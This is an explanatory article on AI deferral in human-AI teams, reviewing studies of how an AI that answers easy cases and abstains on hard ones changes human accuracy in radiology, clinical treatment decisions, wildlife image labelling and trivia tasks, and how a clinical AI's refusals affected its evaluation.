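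Limited capacity also matters in both settings. If a service can send only 1,000 queries an hour to its strongest model, it has to rank queries against one another, as expert choice ranks tokens. Whether a query reaches that model then depends on which other queries arrived that hour. Being passed over is more serious for a query than for a token, because a question that every model declines gets no answer.

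Load balancing carries over much less well to routing among finished models. Experts start out interchangeable, so spreading tokens among them gives each a chance to become useful. Finished models already differ in quality, so giving each an equal share of queries would send many queries to worse models.

The experts are also all trained to reduce the same prediction error, rather than to serve separate interests. An expert that responds too strongly to tokens it handles badly makes the whole model worse, so training tends to correct it. Language models from rival companies are not trained on a shared error, so nothing similar corrects their exaggerated bids.

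## What is left for people when the AI answers first?

If an AI system answers the questions it finds easy and leaves the rest to people, their accuracy can fall even though their skill hasn't changed.

### A harder caseload

Suppose a doctor reads 1,000 scans a month, 800 routine and 200 hard. The doctor is right on 98% of the routine scans and 70% of the hard ones. An AI system then takes 700 of the routine scans and gets 99% of them right.

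| | Routine scans for the doctor | Hard scans for the doctor | Doctor's accuracy | Doctor's errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 800 | 200 | 92.4% | 76 | 76 |
| With the AI | 100 | 200 | 79.3% | 62 | 69 |

The doctor is as accurate as before on each kind of scan, and fewer patients get a wrong result. But the doctor's measured accuracy falls by 13 points, and a manager who compared it with the AI's 99% might conclude that the AI should read everything. The hospital could avoid this mistake by having both read the same random sample of scans.

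That sample would also give the doctor some practice on routine scans. Without it, such practice shrinks to an eighth of what it was. The loss could matter if doctors learn to spot abnormal scans by seeing many normal ones, or if the AI breaks down and the doctor has to read everything again. A half-hour experiment can't show whether skills fade over months or years.

In practice, the cases an AI leaves for people can be very hard. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, many of which contain no animal. Individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time on a broad set of these images. The researchers then showed 198 other people 80 images that an AI had deferred. When shown no message about the AI, these people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two figures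 aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers picked the 80 images so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop on questions about science, long documents, factual searches and deception. People recruited online got 43.5% of all questions right individually and 49.9% by majority vote. On the questions where GPT-5-mini had the lowest confidence, they got 28.4% right. About four points of that fall probably come from the choice of questions, because the low-confidence set drew more heavily on a test that people found hard. GPT-5-mini's accuracy also fell, from 68.9% to 37.7%, so these questions were hard for both people and the model.

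### A lopsided caseload

Deferral can also change how often people see each kind of case. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral systems on chest X-rays, 3.2% of which showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). When the systems deferred about 10% of all scans, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a pneumothorax. If the condition is equally rare among new scans, 12 to 16 of every 100 deferred scans would show one, compared with about three of every 100 scans overall.

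Deferral might help people detect rare diseases. Pesenti and colleagues cite research showing that people who search images miss more targets when no more than 10% of the images contain one. Deferral could raise the share of images showing a rare disease above that level among the cases left for people.

But people can also do badly when most of the cases they are given have the same answer. In tests on galaxy photographs, Pesenti and colleagues removed most examples of one type of galaxy from the training data. That type then made up about 90% of the images deferred by two of the three systems, and 67% of those deferred by the third. The researchers then asked 226 people to each sort 150 deferred images into "smooth" and "non-smooth" galaxies. People whose set was mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people with a balanced set, whichever type it was.

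Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix. Someone who has answered "smooth" fifteen times in a row may start to doubt that answer, as students do when every answer on an exam seems to be C. This explanation comes from exploratory analysis, but if it is right, telling people what mix to expect should help.

The result is a problem for the deferral rule, because a person's chance of being right depends partly on which other cases the AI sends them. An estimate of that chance made before the AI was introduced may be wrong afterwards.

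### When clinicians know that the AI has abstained

Simulations of deferral usually assume that people decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases based on real hospital records. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment.

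Every clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. In one randomly chosen group, the AI gave a score for how likely each condition was. In the other, it replaced some scores with a message that it "defers to you". The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They withheld every wrong score and a few right ones, so about 11% of the withheld scores were right. No real system could choose this accurately, so the experiment tests how people react to abstention, not how well an AI decides when to abstain.

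The table covers the conditions for which the AI's score was wrong or withheld.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Absent conditions treated | Present conditions left untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's score, usually wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding bad scores stopped the AI from causing unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more conditions than they did without the AI (42% versus 31%), a statistically significant increase. Their overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, which was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that for these patients, too little treatment may do more harm than too much.

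The clinicians knew that the AI had abstained, and had ticked a box confirming that it "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but some may still have read the abstention as a "no". The conditions with visible scores may instead have come to mind more easily, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. The clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the change from the baseline.

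Experience with such tools may help. Missed conditions rose by 2 points among the 78 clinicians who had used one before, and by 13 points among the other 181. The experienced group also contained more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so the difference may have another cause.

In the wildlife study, the same kind of message improved people's answers. Accuracy was 61.9% when people learned that the AI had deferred, compared with 58.4% when they learned nothing. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the message as a sign that the image was difficult, so they concentrated harder. Their AI deferred on whole images, so people had no other predictions to distract them, whereas the clinicians saw scores for some conditions but not others.

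Showing people the AI's prediction made them less accurate overall. Seeing the prediction without a deferral message raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI got right but lowered it by 8.7 points on images the AI got wrong. A system that defers should therefore probably not show its prediction.

Radiologists also seem to adjust their effort. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a breast-screening programme in which the AI tagged some scans as normal and made no confident prediction on others. Radiologists spent less time on the scans tagged normal. That may be a sensible use of time, and the other scans may have been harder. But if radiologists look less carefully whenever they see the tag, they are less likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

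### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

A person who receives a hard case can also abstain, perhaps by sending it to a specialist. AI advice seems to make people much less willing to abstain. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also see answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model chosen partly because it was almost always wrong on these questions.

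In three of the experiments, some people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No money at stake: without AI, with AI | Money at stake: without AI, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 36%, 6% | Not tested |
| 1b: stored AI answers on request | 44%, 3% | Not tested |
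| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17%, 1% | 21%, 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with reminders of any payment | 32%, 2% | 41%, 8% |
| 4: as 3, but AI answers always visible | 35%, 1% | 39%, 7% |

People with access to AI answered more questions but got fewer right. With no money at stake, their accuracy over all six questions was 9.2%, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. In the second experiment, they rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, while people without AI rated theirs at 30. Some people with access to AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

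Having money at stake made people more careful, but on average they still lost money, which they could have avoided by declining every question. In the third experiment, people with money at stake and no AI got 27% of the questions right and declined 41%, so they lost about 3 cents each over the six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and declined 8%, so they lost about 36 cents each.

These experiments deliberately used bad advice. If the AI were usually right, it would be sensible for people to answer more often. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would stop declining to the same extent in that case. The participants were also answering film trivia for small sums, and a doctor or lawyer has much more to lose from a wrong answer.

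Even so, the results weaken the case for treating people as an independent fallback. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of questions and a person who checks its answers is right on 80%, with independent errors. Both are wrong on 2% of questions, so the person misses a fifth of the AI's mistakes. If the person copies the AI's answer half the time, both are wrong on 6% of questions, and the person misses three fifths of the mistakes. If the person has also stopped saying "I don't know", they won't pass those questions to anyone else.

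An AI that withholds its answer gives the person nothing to copy. But the person may ask another chatbot, which may have trouble with the same question because language models often share errors. People's errors can also overlap with an AI's even when they never see its answer. In the wildlife study, people who saw no prediction were right on 66.3% of the images the AI had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong.

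### A clinical system that declines

In a study in *Nature Medicine*, researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, tested UpToDate Expert AI, which answers clinicians' questions from a medical reference work. They gave it 100 questions that NYU Langone doctors had asked an in-house version of GPT. It declined 19% of them, according to Dennstädt in *Medicine*, an article on the news site heise. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each declined between 1% and 3%. With so few questions, UpToDate's long-run rate on such queries could be from about 12% to 28%.

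All the systems received the same questions, but their scores seem to combine answers and refusals. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, says three physicians rated each response, and Dennstädt reports 1,800 ratings in total for six systems. That is exactly three ratings per system on each question, so the physicians apparently rated refusals too.

The ranking could depend on how the raters scored refusals. On a scale from 1 to 4, UpToDate averaged 3.17 and Gemini, the best system, averaged 3.62. If every refusal got a 1, UpToDate's 81 answers averaged 3.68, about the same as Gemini's. If refusals got the same average rating as answers, UpToDate's answers averaged 3.17. A high average over those 81 answers could also result from UpToDate declining the hardest questions. A fair test would compare all the systems on the 81 questions UpToDate answered, but neither Dennstädt nor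 Spichak reports that comparison.

The psychiatrist Timothy Lesaca (2026) argues in *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer* that a refusal can be the safest response when a doctor's question leaves out something important, such as the patient's kidney function. Lesaca wants evaluators to check whether each refusal identified the missing information or directed the doctor to help, instead of counting it as a failure.

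UpToDate's refusals may often have a simpler cause, which is that the system can't find relevant UpToDate content. Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues, writing for the company that makes UpToDate, explain in *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care* that the system should avoid responding in that case. A refusal may then mean only that the reference work doesn't cover the question, and another system might answer it well. The question goes back to the doctor, who may have asked it because they didn't know the answer.

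The choice of questions may also have affected which systems did better. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) describes a later study with more than 600 questions from users of OpenEvidence, a clinical system that had scored below the general models in the NYU study. Physicians in the later study rated OpenEvidence above three general models. In each study, the questions came from people who had chosen one kind of tool, and that kind of tool did better. Doctors may learn what to ask each tool. However, the two studies also rated answers differently, and OpenEvidence itself supplied the questions for the later one.

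### When deferral helps

Overall results can improve even when people are left with harder cases. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023) introduced CoDoC, a system that learns whether to rely on an AI's reading of a medical image or on clinicians. In British breast screening, two people read each scan and a further step settles disagreements. Compared with that process, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

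However, Google DeepMind (2023), which helped to develop CoDoC, describes these medical settings as hypothetical. The figures come from existing records, so no clinician knew that an AI had deferred a case to them. The figures hold only if clinicians would make the same decisions when an AI defers cases to them, and the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they would.

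In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report stronger evidence from a Swedish trial called MASAI. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

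The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors find between screenings. According to HealthDay (2026), there were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse, and it did. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups, and AI reduced the amount of reading radiologists had to do.

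Counting interval cancers matters because an AI that wrongly clears a scan leaves no immediate sign of its mistake. But MASAI didn't test an AI that answers alone, since at least one radiologist read every scan. Removing that radiologist may be riskier. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* reviews earlier studies in which an AI cleared the scans most likely to be normal and sent radiologists the rest. Those studies suggested that large cuts in radiologists' workload might mean missing an unacceptable number of cancers.

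Deferral helped much less in the tests by Xu and colleagues. People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to about 78%. Choosing by confidence raised it to only 69.3%, because the model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers on the low-confidence questions. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

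Saving work is easier. Bondi and colleagues estimate that if the wildlife AI deferred 1% of its images, people would need to check about 1,000 a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most three hours instead of about 300. In hospitals, the savings may be smaller than they sound. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* calculates that replacing one of the two readers in Norwegian breast screening would halve the time radiologists spend reading those scans but have only a low to moderate effect on their total workload. Each reading takes 30 to 60 seconds, and radiologists at these centres also examine women who already have symptoms.
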